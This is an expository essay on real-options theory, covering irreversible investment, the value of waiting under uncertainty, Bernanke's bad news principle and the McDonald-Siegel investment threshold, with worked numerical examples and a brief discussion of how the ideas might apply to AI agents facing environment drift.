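# Volatility and the value of waiting: real-options theory and AI agents in changing environments

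## Irreversible commitments and what delay is worth

Real-options theory is the branch of economics that studies commitments a decision-maker can postpone but cannot undo. A company that builds a steel plant, or a government that cuts a canal through a wetland, gives up both the money it spends and the chance to decide later with better information. Economists value that chance much as they would a financial option, which is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. A "real" option is the same kind of right over a factory, a mine or a piece of land. The theory's best-known result is that greater uncertainty about the payoff makes the right to wait more valuable, so a careful decision-maker requires a higher expected payoff before committing.

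Economists developed these ideas for firms and public works, but the reasoning may also apply to AI agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. These agents can face steps that they cannot reverse, and their surroundings often change while they act. If uncertainty gives a firm a reason to wait, a changing environment might give an agent a stronger reason to keep its options open. Whether that inference is sound depends on why waiting is valuable in the economic case, which a small numerical example mostly shows.

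### The widget factory

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. Construction takes no time, and the factory produces one widget a year forever with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there forever. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year, so a dollar next year is worth 1/1.1 dollars now. The investment is irreversible, meaning that the firm cannot recover its cost if things turn out badly, because nobody will buy the factory back.

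The usual way to judge such a project is its net present value (NPV), the discounted expected receipts minus the cost. The expected price is $100 in every future year, so for a factory built today

NPV (build now) = −800 + 100 + 100/1.1 + 100/1.1² + … = −800 + 1,100 = $300.

Business schools commonly teach the NPV rule, which is to invest whenever this number is positive. A firm that follows the rule would build here.

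Now suppose that the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. In half of all cases it spends $800 next year and sells at $150 from then on. In the other half it spends nothing, because a factory selling widgets at $50 would be worth only $550. Seen from today,

NPV (wait) = ½ × (−800/1.1 + 150/1.1 + 150/1.1² + …) = ½ × (−727 + 1,500) = $386.

Waiting is worth $86 more than building now. This difference is the value of waiting, or how much more the right to decide later is worth than the better of committing now and never committing.

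Pindyck also explains the result in terms of cost. When the firm builds the factory, it gives up an opportunity worth $386. The full cost of the factory is therefore $800 plus $386, or $1,186, which exceeds the factory's value of $1,100. On this view, the NPV rule fails because it leaves out the value of the lost opportunity.

The methods traders use to price financial options give the same $386. Suppose an investor owns the right to build the factory and has sold 8.5 widgets short, meaning the widgets were borrowed and must later be returned. If the price rises to $150, the right is worth $850 and the investor owes widgets worth $1,275. If it falls to $50, the right is worth nothing and the investor owes $425. The balance is minus $425 either way, so the position has no risk and must earn the riskless 10%. For it to earn that after the investor pays the widgets' lender an $85 fee for the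 year, the right must be worth $386.

The gap between the two decision rules can be wide. Pindyck varies the cost of the factory and finds that waiting is better at any cost above $642. At $642, the firm is indifferent, even though building today has an NPV of $458. With the cost back at $800, he varies the probability of a price rise and finds that waiting is better until it reaches 0.88, where building today has an NPV of $680. A project with a high NPV can thus still be worth postponing if there is a modest chance that next year's news will make it look like a mistake.

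### What the result requires

Pindyck's two conditions are that the investment is irreversible and that the firm can delay it. If the choice were now or never, the firm would have no later opportunity to preserve and should take its $300. This can happen when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for one firm, or when a patent or mining lease is about to expire. Irreversibility matters less when the possible delay is shorter or costs more.

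If the builder promised to buy the factory back next year for the full $800, the investment would be reversible. The firm could build today, sell one widget for $100, and return the factory if the price fell. That plan is worth $414, which is $27 more than waiting. The difference is this year's revenue of $100 less a year's interest on $800, which comes to $80 next year or about $73 today. The spread of future prices does not affect this difference. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* makes the general point that when an investment is reversible, the firm compares current revenue with the current cost of capital, and uncertainty does not affect the timing.

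A small loss on resale is enough to make waiting worthwhile again. In the widget example, investing now and waiting are worth the same at a resale price of $740, so the firm should wait if it stands to lose more than $60 of its $800. Most business assets would lose a larger share than that. A steel plant is useful only to steelmakers, who will not want it when demand for steel is low, and Pindyck notes that even new office equipment, cars and computers resell well below their purchase price. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) state in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that an option to disinvest later raises the incentive to invest today, while an option to expand later generally lowers it.

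For delay to be worthwhile, the firm must also learn something by waiting. In Pindyck's example, it learns the new price after a year. If it had to choose next year without seeing that price, delay would save some interest but forfeit a year's revenue. Waiting would be worth $273, and the firm should build at once. *Monetary Policy Actions and the Incentive to Invest* (2004) treats the later resolution of uncertainty as a separate condition from irreversibility. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) concludes that uncertainty with no prospect of early resolution does not affect the decision to invest.

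The firm waits because it can act on what it learns, not because it fears risk, and a risk-neutral firm would also wait. Pindyck supposes that the firm can sell its future widgets in advance at the expected price of $100, which removes every fluctuation from its income. Building today would still have an NPV of $300, and waiting would still be worth $386.

### A wider spread, and the bad news principle

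The example makes it easy to isolate the effect of uncertainty. Let next year's price be 100 + s or 100 − s dollars, again with equal odds. Pindyck's case is s = 50. Changing s leaves the expected price at $100, so building today has an NPV of $300 whatever the spread. The worth of waiting does change:

| Spread s | Possible prices next year | Build now | Wait a year | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
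| 20 | $120 or $80 | $300 | $273 | $0 |
| 30 | $130 or $70 | $300 | $286 | $0 |
| 32.7 | $132.70 or $67.30 | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| 50 | $150 or $50 | $300 | $386 | $86 |
| 80 | $180 or $20 | $300 | $536 | $236 |

When the spread s is small, the firm would build next year at either price, so learning the price would not change its decision and waiting only costs money. Once s exceeds about 27.3, the firm would not build at the lower price, so learning the price becomes useful. But waiting is better than building now only when s exceeds about 32.7.

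Subtracting one plan from the other shows why. When the lower price is bad enough to deter the firm, the advantage of waiting is

−100 + 72.73 + ½ × [727.27 − 10 × (100 − s)].

The 100 is the first year's revenue, which the firm loses by waiting. The 72.73 is the interest it saves by paying the $800 one year later. The last term is the expected loss it avoids by not investing if the price falls, which happens with probability one half. It would otherwise spend $727.27 in present value for income worth ten times the lower price. At s = 50, the avoided loss contributes $113.64, and the three terms sum to $86.36. At s = 30, it contributes only $13.64, which is less than the $27.27 by which the lost revenue exceeds the saved interest.

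The higher price, 100 + s, does not appear in this expression because a firm that builds now and a firm that waits will both own a factory if the price rises, and both will collect the same income from next year on. If the higher price is $250 instead of $150, and the lower price is still $50, building now is worth $800 and waiting is worth $886. The difference is still $86. Spreading the prices further apart favours delay only because it reduces the lower price.

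This is the bad news principle, which the economist Ben Bernanke formulated for irreversible investment in general. Given the current return, willingness to invest now depends on how bad the bad news might be, not on how good the good news might be. Under the rule in Bernanke's 1980 paper, an investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's information will reveal the commitment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. For the widget factory, the cost of delay is $27 and the expected mistake is ½ × $227, or about $114, so the firm waits. Bernanke also proves that stretching the unfavourable side of the distribution leads an undecided investor to wait, whatever happens on the favourable side, even if the overall change makes the project look more attractive.

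Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke’s “Bad News Principle”*, carries the argument over to a profit that rises or falls every period without end. He compares building now with waiting until profit reaches the next higher level. Everything that the project earns after that moment is common to both plans and cancels out. What remains is the condition

E > (1 − B) × I,

where I is the cost of the investment, E is the present value of what the project would earn before the good news arrives, and B is the expected discount factor for a payment made on its arrival, counted as zero if it never comes. If the condition holds, the firm should build at once. For the widget factory E is $350: $100 for certain, plus an even chance of the $500 that a lasting price of $50 would bring. The right-hand side is $436, so the firm should wait, and the shortfall is once more $86.

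Maoz uses this to correct an interpretation by Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, who described waiting as a trade between a larger net benefit and an earlier one. That description fits a project with a single payoff. When a project yields a stream of income, a firm that waits gives up earnings in the meantime but lowers the present value of its cost, and the larger benefit that lies ahead does not affect the choice. A price ceiling or tax that takes effect only at high profits can therefore lower a project's value without changing the point at which a firm should invest.

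The principle applies only when the good news is good enough that a firm that waited would then build, which in the widget example means a price above about $73. Beyond that point, the size of the good outcome affects how much the opportunity is worth but not whether to act now or later. The odds of good news do affect the timing, because they determine the odds of bad news. More uncertainty therefore encourages delay only if it makes the downside worse or more likely and the firm can escape that downside by waiting.

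### Where the idea came from

The argument appeared first in the economics of conservation. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, open with the example of a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would permanently damage the ecology, while postponing it would leave every option available, so the benefits should exceed the costs by some positive margin before construction begins. They credit the observation to John Krutilla (1967) and to Claude Henry's paper on the irreversibility effect (1974).

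In that same year, Arrow and Fisher (1974) formalized the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a choice in two periods. A planner can preserve a tract of land or develop it, development now rules out preservation later, and the future benefits become clear at the start of the second period. Replacing the uncertain future benefits with their expected value undervalues preservation, because the average of the best choices made after learning is at least as high as the best average from one choice made beforehand. Fisher attributes this practice to generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included. Environmental economists call the gain from learning first quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying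 an irreversible action.

Bernanke applied the reasoning to macroeconomics to explain why business investment swings so sharply over the cycle. McDonald and Siegel let a project's value fluctuate continuously and derived an explicit formula for the level it should reach before a firm commits. Their simulations show that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost (McDonald and Siegel, 1986). Avinash Dixit and Pindyck collected these results and many others in a 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*, which presents a widget factory much like the one above.

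Fisher maintains that the option value in that book and the older quasi-option value are formally equivalent, but they differ in the widget example. A firm that waits would have $273 without learning and $386 with it, so the information is worth $114 to a firm that has already decided to wait. The value of waiting is only $86, because it also subtracts the $27 cost of delay. In Fisher's algebra, the two values are equal only when postponing would be the better choice even without any prospect of learning, which is not the case here. The distinction matters beyond the history of the subject because valuable information can still be worth less than the cost of waiting for it.

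### Agents, environments and two meanings of "drift"

Computer scientists commonly model an artificial agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards the agent collects. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A discount factor gives later rewards less weight, as an interest rate does. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

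The widget factory fits this description. The firm starts in the state "no factory, price $100", where it can build or wait. Either way, the price in the next state is $150 or $50 with equal probability. Once the firm has built, no action leads back to a state without a factory, which is what irreversibility means in an MDP. The two NPV calculations compare the value of building with the value of waiting in the starting state.

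In this example, the price changes according to fixed odds that the firm knows. Environment drift is a change over time in the rules themselves, meaning how an agent's actions lead to outcomes and rewards. A warehouse robot faces drift when somebody locks a door that used to open, and a trading program faces it when a profitable strategy stops making money. Whether a change counts as drift depends partly on how the modeller describes the environment. If the rules switch according to fixed odds and the agent can observe which rules are in force, the modeller can include the current rules in the state and get an ordinary, larger MDP. An agent that cannot tell which rules apply has a harder problem, because it may discover a change only by acting on outdated assumptions.

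Economists have also studied environments whose rules change. Bernanke imagines an economy that imports energy from a cartel of uncertain duration. The best investment is energy-intensive machinery if the cartel collapses and energy-saving machinery if it lasts. At first investors doubt the cartel will last and keep building energy-intensive machinery. As it survives, they stop investing and let idle resources accumulate, even though either kind of machinery would earn a positive return and idle resources earn none. Once they are confident that the cartel is permanent, they put all the accumulated resources into energy-saving machinery. The journal version, Bernanke (1983), describes this as an environment whose "underlying stochastic structure is itself subject to random change", which is close to what machine-learning researchers call drift.

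The word itself invites a mistake, however. In stochastic calculus, the mathematics of continuous random movement on which real-options theory relies, drift is the predictable part of a process. Pindyck's appendix writes a small change in a quantity x as

dx = a(x,t) dt + b(x,t) dz,

where dz is a purely random disturbance with an average of zero. He calls a the expected drift rate and b² the variance rate. A project whose value is certain to grow by 2% a year has drift in this sense and no uncertainty whatever. In machine learning, drift means any change in the relation between what a system does or observes and what follows, whether gradual or sudden, foreseeable or not. An argument that runs from "the environment drifts" to "uncertainty is high" to "waiting is valuable" can slip from one sense to the other unnoticed. Separate terms prevent this: trend (α) for the predictable growth of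 a project's value, volatility (σ) for the size of its unpredictable proportional changes, and environment drift for changes in the rules.

The question is whether an AI agent in a drifting environment has more incentive to keep its options open for the same reason that a firm in a volatile market has more incentive to delay. The widget factory is a favourable case for waiting because the price change is permanent, the firm sees it before deciding, and the firm can keep its option open by leaving its money in the bank. An agent's environment, by contrast, may change and soon change back, or change again before the agent has noticed. In mathematical work on power-seeking by AI systems, "keeping options open" refers to an agent's tendency to steer towards states from which it can still reach many outcomes, which can require acting at once rather than waiting.

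## The standard model and its investment threshold

In the widget factory, all uncertainty ends after a year. The future value of most projects stays uncertain however long the firm waits, because news keeps arriving. McDonald and Siegel built a model for this case, and Dixit and Pindyck made it the standard one in their 1994 book. Its solution is the project value at which the firm should stop waiting and invest.

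### A project whose value keeps changing

A firm may pay a fixed cost I, once, at any time it chooses, and receive a project worth V. The value V is the present value of the project's expected receipts, and the firm always knows what it is today. The firm cannot recover I, and its right to invest never expires. Over a very short time dt, the value changes by

dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Here α is the annual trend, σ is the annual volatility, and dz is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation √dt, independent of all earlier draws. If α = 0 and σ = 0.2, the value typically moves about 20% up or down in a year. This process is called geometric Brownian motion. Each shock permanently scales the value up or down, so the range of possible values widens with time.

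In the standard model, a firm gains by waiting because it sees how the project's value, V, has moved before it commits, even though it never learns what the project will eventually be worth. Pindyck contrasts this with Bernanke's model, in which waiting makes the future less uncertain. He also corrects the economist Sweder van Wijnbergen, who had claimed that waiting is worthwhile only if uncertainty falls over time.

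Suppose for now that the firm is risk-neutral and discounts at the rate r. The owner of a project then earns r from the trend α and the payout rate δ together, so r = α + δ. Pindyck's example is an apartment building, where the rent is the payout and the rise in the building's price is the trend. Someone who holds only a right to buy the building benefits from the rising price but collects no rent.

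### From the Bellman equation to the threshold

Let F(V) be the value of the right to invest. While the firm waits, this right pays no income, so the only return on it is the expected growth in its own value:

rF dt = E[dF].

This is a Bellman equation, which links the value of a situation now to the best value attainable a moment later. The left side is the interest that F would earn in the bank, and the right side is the expected gain from holding the right to invest. The two must be equal as long as waiting is the best plan.

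To work out E[dF], economists use a rule called Itô's lemma. In ordinary calculus, a small change in F is the slope F′ times the change in V. A random change needs a second term, because its typical size over a short time is proportional to √dt. Its square is therefore proportional to dt, which is too large to ignore:

dF = F′ dV + ½F″ (dV)², where (dV)² = σ²V² dt.

F″ is the rate at which the slope increases. Averaging over the random draw, whose mean is zero, and writing r − δ for α turns the Bellman equation into

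½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0.

The σ² term is the firm's gain from volatility. Because the firm can decline a bad project, F curves upwards, so a rise in V adds more to the value of the right to invest than an equal fall takes away.

The usual way to solve this equation is to guess that F(V) = aV^β, where a and β are constants. With that guess, every term is a multiple of aV^β, which cancels and leaves a quadratic in β:

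½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

The left side equals −r at β = 0 and −δ at β = 1, and it is positive when |β| is large, so one root is negative and the other is greater than one. Any linear combination of the two powers of V satisfies the Bellman equation, so finding the firm's solution requires three boundary conditions.

If V reached zero it would stay there, because its changes are proportional to its level. A right to buy a permanently worthless project is worthless, so F(0) = 0. This rules out the negative root, because a negative power of V grows without limit as V approaches zero. From here on, β means the root above one.

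At the investment threshold V*, the firm gives up the right to invest and receives the project less its cost. It must be indifferent between investing and waiting at that point, so F(V*) = V* − I, a condition economists call value matching. The remaining condition, smooth pasting, is F′(V*) = 1. It means that the value of the right has the same slope at the threshold as the payoff V − I, which rises one for one with V.

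The slope of aV^β is βF/V. Putting V* − I for F and setting the slope to one gives β(V* − I)/V* = 1, or

V* = I·β/(β − 1).

Value matching then gives a = (V* − I)/(V*)^β. Because β exceeds one, the threshold is always above the cost.

Pindyck's base case has r = δ = 0.04, σ = 0.2 and I = 1. The trend is then zero, and the quadratic reduces to 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, or β(β − 1) = 2, which has roots 2 and −1. With β = 2, the threshold is V* = 2, the constant a is ¼, and F(V) = V²/4 for V up to 2.

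| Project value V | Invest now (V − 1) | Keep the right (V²/4) | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A one-year version of the Bellman equation confirms that the right to invest is worth 0.25 at V = 1. If the project's value rises or falls by 20% over the year with equal odds, the right becomes worth 1.2²/4 = 0.36 or 0.8²/4 = 0.16. The average is 0.26, which is 4% more than 0.25 and exactly the return the firm requires.

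The right to invest is worth 0.25 even though investing today would yield nothing. The firm receives a payoff of 1 if V reaches 2. The chance of this is one half, because with no trend the average of V stays at 1, and the paths that never reach 2 eventually dwindle towards zero. Discounting halves the expected payoff again, as a fixed wait of about 17 years would. McDonald and Siegel note that whenever α is below ½σ², the project may never become good enough, so a firm that follows the rule correctly may wait forever.

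### Why the slopes must match

Value matching alone does not identify the threshold. The firm could adopt any threshold C above the current value, and its right would then be worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^β.

A firm that invests when V first reaches C receives a payoff of C − I. McDonald and Siegel obtain (V/C)^β as the expected discount factor for that moment, counted as zero if V never reaches C. C is fixed because the right to invest has no expiry date, so a firm that sees the same V next year faces the same problem again. If the right expired, the threshold would depend on the time left and would equal I on the last day. Firms would generally have to calculate the threshold for each date numerically, working backwards from the expiry date.

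In the worked case, with V = 1 today, different thresholds give these results:

| Threshold C | Value of the right at V = 1 | Slope of F at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3.0 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| 4.0 | 0.19 | 1.50 |

The right to invest is worth most at C = 2, where the slope also equals one. Smooth pasting is therefore the first-order condition for choosing the best threshold, as Shackleton and Sødal explain in *Smooth pasting as rate of return equalization* (2005). They credit Paul Samuelson with proposing the condition in 1965 and Robert Merton with proving it in 1973. Brekke and Øksendal later showed that, under weak constraints, the condition is also sufficient for an optimum.

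A firm with the wrong threshold would have a reason to change it. If the firm plans to invest when V reaches 1.5, investing at that point yields 0.5. If it waits another day, V will typically move by about 0.016. If V rises, the firm invests and gains the full 0.016. If V falls, the firm keeps waiting, and its right to invest loses only two-thirds of that amount, because the slope of the right's value with respect to V is 0.67. The average gain from waiting is about 0.0026, nearly fifty times the day's interest on 0.5. Waiting a little longer produces a gain whenever the slope at the threshold is below one, because random movements in V over a short time are much larger than the cost of the delay.

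A threshold of 3 is too high. At V = 2, the right to invest is worth 0.89 if the firm waits for V to reach 3, but investing immediately would yield 1.

Rearranging the threshold formula gives (V* − I)/V* = 1/β. Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal (1999), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Investment Rules*, point out that a monopolist's pricing rule has the same form. The monopolist sets its markup over marginal cost, as a share of price, equal to one over the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales it loses when it raises the price by 1%. In the investment problem, raising the threshold by 1% lowers the expected discount factor by about β%. A higher threshold brings a larger but later payoff, much as a higher price brings more profit per sale but fewer sales. Maoz's objection to this account, which concerns what a firm gives up when its project yields a stream of income, does not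 change the formula.

### Waiting for twice the cost

The threshold of 2 in the worked case follows a rule of thumb in McDonald and Siegel's paper. When the trend is zero and σ² equals r, the quadratic again reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Their example has an interest rate of 2% and a σ² of 0.02, which is a standard deviation of about 14% a year. That is below the 20% they give for stock market returns, and Pindyck considers 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. An ordinary project can therefore have a threshold well above the NPV rule's threshold of 1.

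With the same figures, the right to invest is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost when the project would only break even today. It is still worth 6.3 cents if the firm expects the project to lose 5% of its value each year. The factor of two depends on these figures. McDonald and Siegel's thresholds range from 1.04 times the cost, when the firm expects the project to lose a quarter of its value each year, to about 27 times, when the standard deviation is 100% a year. In the version published in 1986, they value the option for risk-averse investors with well-diversified holdings and get a similar result.

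The cost of investing, I, can also fluctuate. The firm then compares the ratio of the project's value to its cost, V/I, with a threshold, because doubling the project's scale should double the value of the right to invest without changing when to invest. The volatility that matters is that of the ratio. If value and cost always change in the same proportion, the ratio has no volatility, and waiting gives the firm no useful information, however much both move.

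### The cost of waiting

A firm that waits forgoes the project's payout but keeps earning interest on the money it has not spent. At V = 2 in the worked case, the payout would be 0.08 a year and the interest is 0.04, so waiting costs 0.04 a year. The gain from volatility, ½σ²V²F″, is ½ × 0.04 × 4 × ½ = 0.04. This equals the cost of waiting, so V = 2 is the investment threshold. At V = 1, the payout and the interest are equal, so waiting costs nothing and the firm keeps the whole gain from volatility.

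A higher payout rate makes waiting more expensive and lowers the threshold. With r, σ and I as before, the results are:

| Payout rate δ | Implied trend α | β | Threshold V* | Value of the right at V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.19 | 6.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.08 | −0.04 | 3.56 | 1.39 | 0.12 |
| 0.16 | −0.12 | 7.27 | 1.16 | 0.05 |

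As δ approaches zero, β approaches one and the threshold rises without limit. With no payout, the firm gets all of the project's growth by holding the right and loses nothing by delaying the payment of I, so it should never invest, however high the NPV. Reside (2022), in *Real Options*, observes that the right is then worth as much as the project itself, which is why the model requires a trend below the discount rate.

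When the payout rate δ is very large, the right to invest is almost worthless for any project worth less than it costs, and the threshold falls towards I. The firm then effectively chooses between investing now and never investing, so the NPV rule applies again. Pindyck mentions that δ can also represent losses from delay other than forgone cash, such as those from competitors entering and expanding.

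Because r = α + δ, a change in the interest rate must also change the trend or the payout rate, and the effect on the threshold depends on which one changes. If r doubles to 0.08 in the worked case and δ stays at 0.04, the trend rises from zero to 0.04 and the threshold rises from 2 to 2.78. If the trend stays at zero, the payout rate doubles and the threshold falls to 1.64. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed and finds that a higher interest rate encourages waiting, while McDonald and Siegel hold the trend fixed and find the opposite. Both results are correct, so a prediction about the effect of interest rates needs to specify what happens to the project's trend.

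### Solving the model with and without markets

The Bellman equation above comes from dynamic programming, which finds the best current action by valuing the situations each action can lead to. This method requires a discount rate, which has so far been assumed to be r. Option pricing can avoid that assumption if the firm or its investors can trade an asset whose price tracks the project's value.

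The method extends the hedge used for the widget factory. An investor holds the right to invest and sells F′ units of the project short. At V = 1 in the worked case, F′ is ½, so the position is worth 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. If V rises by 20%, the position is worth 0.36 − 0.60 = −0.24, and if V falls by 20%, it is worth 0.16 − 0.40 = −0.24. The investor must also pay the 0.02 payout on the half project sold short, which leaves −0.26 at the end of the year. The change of −0.01 is 4% of −0.25, which matches the riskless rate.

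In continuous time, the investor adjusts the short position as V moves so that all the terms in dz cancel. The combined position then carries no risk and must earn the riskless rate, which gives the same equation for F as before. The actual trend of V drops out, so the investor needs the riskless rate, the payout rate and the volatility, but no estimate of growth or view about how much risk people will tolerate.

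Shackleton and Sødal use this setting to give smooth pasting a financial meaning. Suppose the riskless rate is 4% and investors require 6% on the project because of its risk. Because β = 2, the right to invest moves twice as much as the project in percentage terms, so it earns 4% plus twice the 2% premium, or 8%. An investor who owns the project at V = 2 and owes its cost of 1 earns 0.12 and pays 0.04 in interest, which leaves 0.08, or 8% of the net payoff of 1. At the threshold, the firm exchanges one asset for another with the same value and the same expected return. Investors who disagree about the risk premium still agree about when to invest, because the premium affects both returns equally.

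Option pricing requires spanning, which means that some asset, or a portfolio that traders keep adjusting, must be perfectly correlated with V. Pindyck thinks that this holds for most commodities and many manufactured goods, but may fail for a new product unrelated to any existing one. Without spanning, a firm can still use dynamic programming, with its own discount rate ρ in place of r and a payout rate of ρ − α. The threshold formula keeps the same form, but Pindyck explains that no theory identifies the correct ρ without restrictive assumptions about the preferences of investors or managers.

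An agent without markets would use dynamic programming. At each moment, it would compare the payoff from committing, V − I, with the discounted expected value of still having the choice a moment later, and choose the larger. The same calculation solves a Markov decision process, where the discount factor is given as part of the problem. This factor strongly affects how high V must be before the agent commits. With a trend of zero and σ = 0.2, the threshold is 1.64 times the cost at a discount rate of 8%, twice the cost at 4%, and 3.73 times at 1%.

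The agent would also need to know α and σ. Pindyck concedes that these can be hard to measure even for a well-defined factory, and that it is not always clear which random process a price follows. The formula applies when both numbers are known and constant. The project's value may then be highly volatile, but the random process it follows stays the same.

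## What higher volatility changes, and what it leaves open

In the standard model, a firm invests when its project's value V reaches V* = I·β/(β − 1), and volatility affects this threshold only through β. Economists study the effect using a comparative static, which compares the best decisions of two firms that differ only in volatility. Each firm knows its volatility σ, which never changes, so the comparison does not describe how one firm would respond if its market suddenly became more turbulent.

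### Why the threshold rises

β is the root above one of the quadratic

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

Call the left side Q. If σ rises, β must adjust to keep Q at zero, so

dβ/dσ = −(∂Q/∂σ) / (∂Q/∂β).

The derivative of Q with respect to σ is σβ(β − 1), which is positive because β exceeds one. The derivative with respect to β is σ²(β − ½) + r − δ. Its sign is not obvious while r − δ may be negative, but the quadratic itself gives r − δ = r/β − ½σ²(β − 1). Substituting this leaves ½σ²β + r/β, which is positive. Therefore

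dβ/dσ = −σβ(β − 1) / (½σ²β + r/β) < 0.

The ratio β/(β − 1) equals 1 + 1/(β − 1), so both it and V* rise as β falls. Wong (2008) does the same differentiation in *On the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* and finds that the threshold rises with σ at every level of σ if the payout rate δ stays fixed. In the worked case, with r = δ = 0.04, I = 1 and σ = 0.2, the formula gives dβ/dσ = −6.7. One extra percentage point of volatility raises the threshold from 2 to about 2.07.

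| Volatility σ | β | Threshold V* | Value of the right at V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.37 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.57 | 2.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.37 | 3.73 | 0.45 |

As σ approaches zero, the threshold in this table approaches the cost of 1 and the firm follows the NPV rule, but only because the trend is zero. If the project's value were certain to grow by 2% a year and the interest rate were 4%, the firm should still wait until the project was worth r/(r − α) = 2 times its cost. The firm would learn nothing by waiting, but the project's value would grow and the firm would pay the cost later. A threshold well above cost therefore doesn't prove that uncertainty is causing the delay.

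### Where the extra value comes from

The right to invest gains value from volatility because F curves upwards. At σ = 0.2, the right is worth 0.25 when V = 1. If V now moves 30% up or down in a year instead of 20%, the right would be worth 0.42 or 0.12 by the old formula, V²/4, for an average of 0.27. That is a return of 9% when the firm requires only 4%, so 0.25 is too low.

A firm would get most of the gain from higher volatility without changing its threshold. For any threshold C above V, the right is worth (C − I) × (V/C)^β, which increases as β falls. In the worked case, if the firm kept its threshold at 2 while volatility rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the value of its right would rise from 0.25 to 0.34. Raising the threshold to 2.76 would add only 0.02 more.

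If V has no trend and the threshold stays at 2, higher volatility makes the right worth more only because V, when it does reach 2, tends to get there sooner. V has a one-half chance of ever doubling from 1 to 2, whatever its volatility, and the payoff on arrival is also the same.

As with the widget factory, this result doesn't depend on the firm disliking risk. Pindyck points out that a risk-neutral firm would raise its threshold too.

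### A higher threshold need not mean later investment

The standard real-options model implies that higher volatility makes the right to invest more valuable and raises the threshold for investing. Further conditions are needed to conclude that higher volatility also delays investment, though discussions of real options often conflate these three claims.

Pindyck infers directly from the higher threshold that a firm will invest less. He suggests this helps explain how oil companies behaved in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and uncertainty about future prices seemed to rise. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are rights to drill later, but spent less on developing oilfields. This fits the distinction between the value of an option and its use. However, lower oil prices would have discouraged development even if uncertainty had not increased, so we cannot use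 this episode to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of lower prices.

Higher volatility is certain to delay investment in some projects. If V is 2.2, a firm invests today at a volatility of 0.2 but waits for V to reach 2.76 at a volatility of 0.3. If a firm would wait at either volatility, the higher one raises the value V must reach but also makes V move faster, so the wait can be longer or shorter.

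The chance that V reaches the threshold within T years measures the net result. Let x = ln(V*/V) be the distance to the threshold in logarithms, and let m = α − ½σ² be the average yearly change in the logarithm of V. Adding up the first-passage density in Wong's paper, which gives the likelihood of first reaching the threshold at each date, produces

P(T) = N((mT − x)/(σ√T)) + e^(2mx/σ²) × N((−mT − x)/(σ√T)).

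Here N(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z. The first term is the chance that V is above the threshold at the end of the period. The second adds the chance that V reached the threshold earlier but ended below it, because the firm has already invested in that case.

One example is a project worth V = 0.8, with no trend and a ten-year horizon. At σ = 0.2, the threshold is 2, so x = 0.916 and m = −0.02. The formula gives N(−1.77) + 0.4 × N(−1.13) = 0.039 + 0.051, or a 9.0% chance of investing. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

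| Volatility σ | Threshold V* | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 0.8% | 5.1% | 30.3% | 56.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.5% | 9.0% | 29.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.76 | 3.3% | 9.6% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| 0.4 | 3.73 | 3.7% | 9.2% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.92 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 15.7% | 16.3% |

Over ten years, the chance of investing nearly doubles as σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, then declines slowly. Over five years, it rises throughout the table, and over fifty years it falls. The opposing effects are large even where they nearly cancel. If σ rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and the firm kept its threshold at 2, the ten-year chance would increase from 9% to 20%. The higher threshold reduces it to 9.6%.

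The effect also depends on the starting point. At V = 1.9, just below the lower threshold, the same rise in volatility cuts the chance of investing within ten years from 91% to 56%. Higher volatility therefore holds back projects that were close to the threshold, but it can speed up some that were far below it.

Sudipto Sarkar reported a result of this kind in *On the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship in a Real Options Model* (2000). *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model* (Wong, 2006) describes Sarkar's paper as showing that the probability of reaching the threshold within a set period need not move in one direction as volatility rises. Sarkar allowed the discount rate to depend on volatility, but the table above shows the same kind of result with a fixed rate, so the result does not depend on that feature.

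Wong prefers to measure timing by the expected wait, which has a simpler formula:

expected time = ln(V*/V) / (α − ½σ²).

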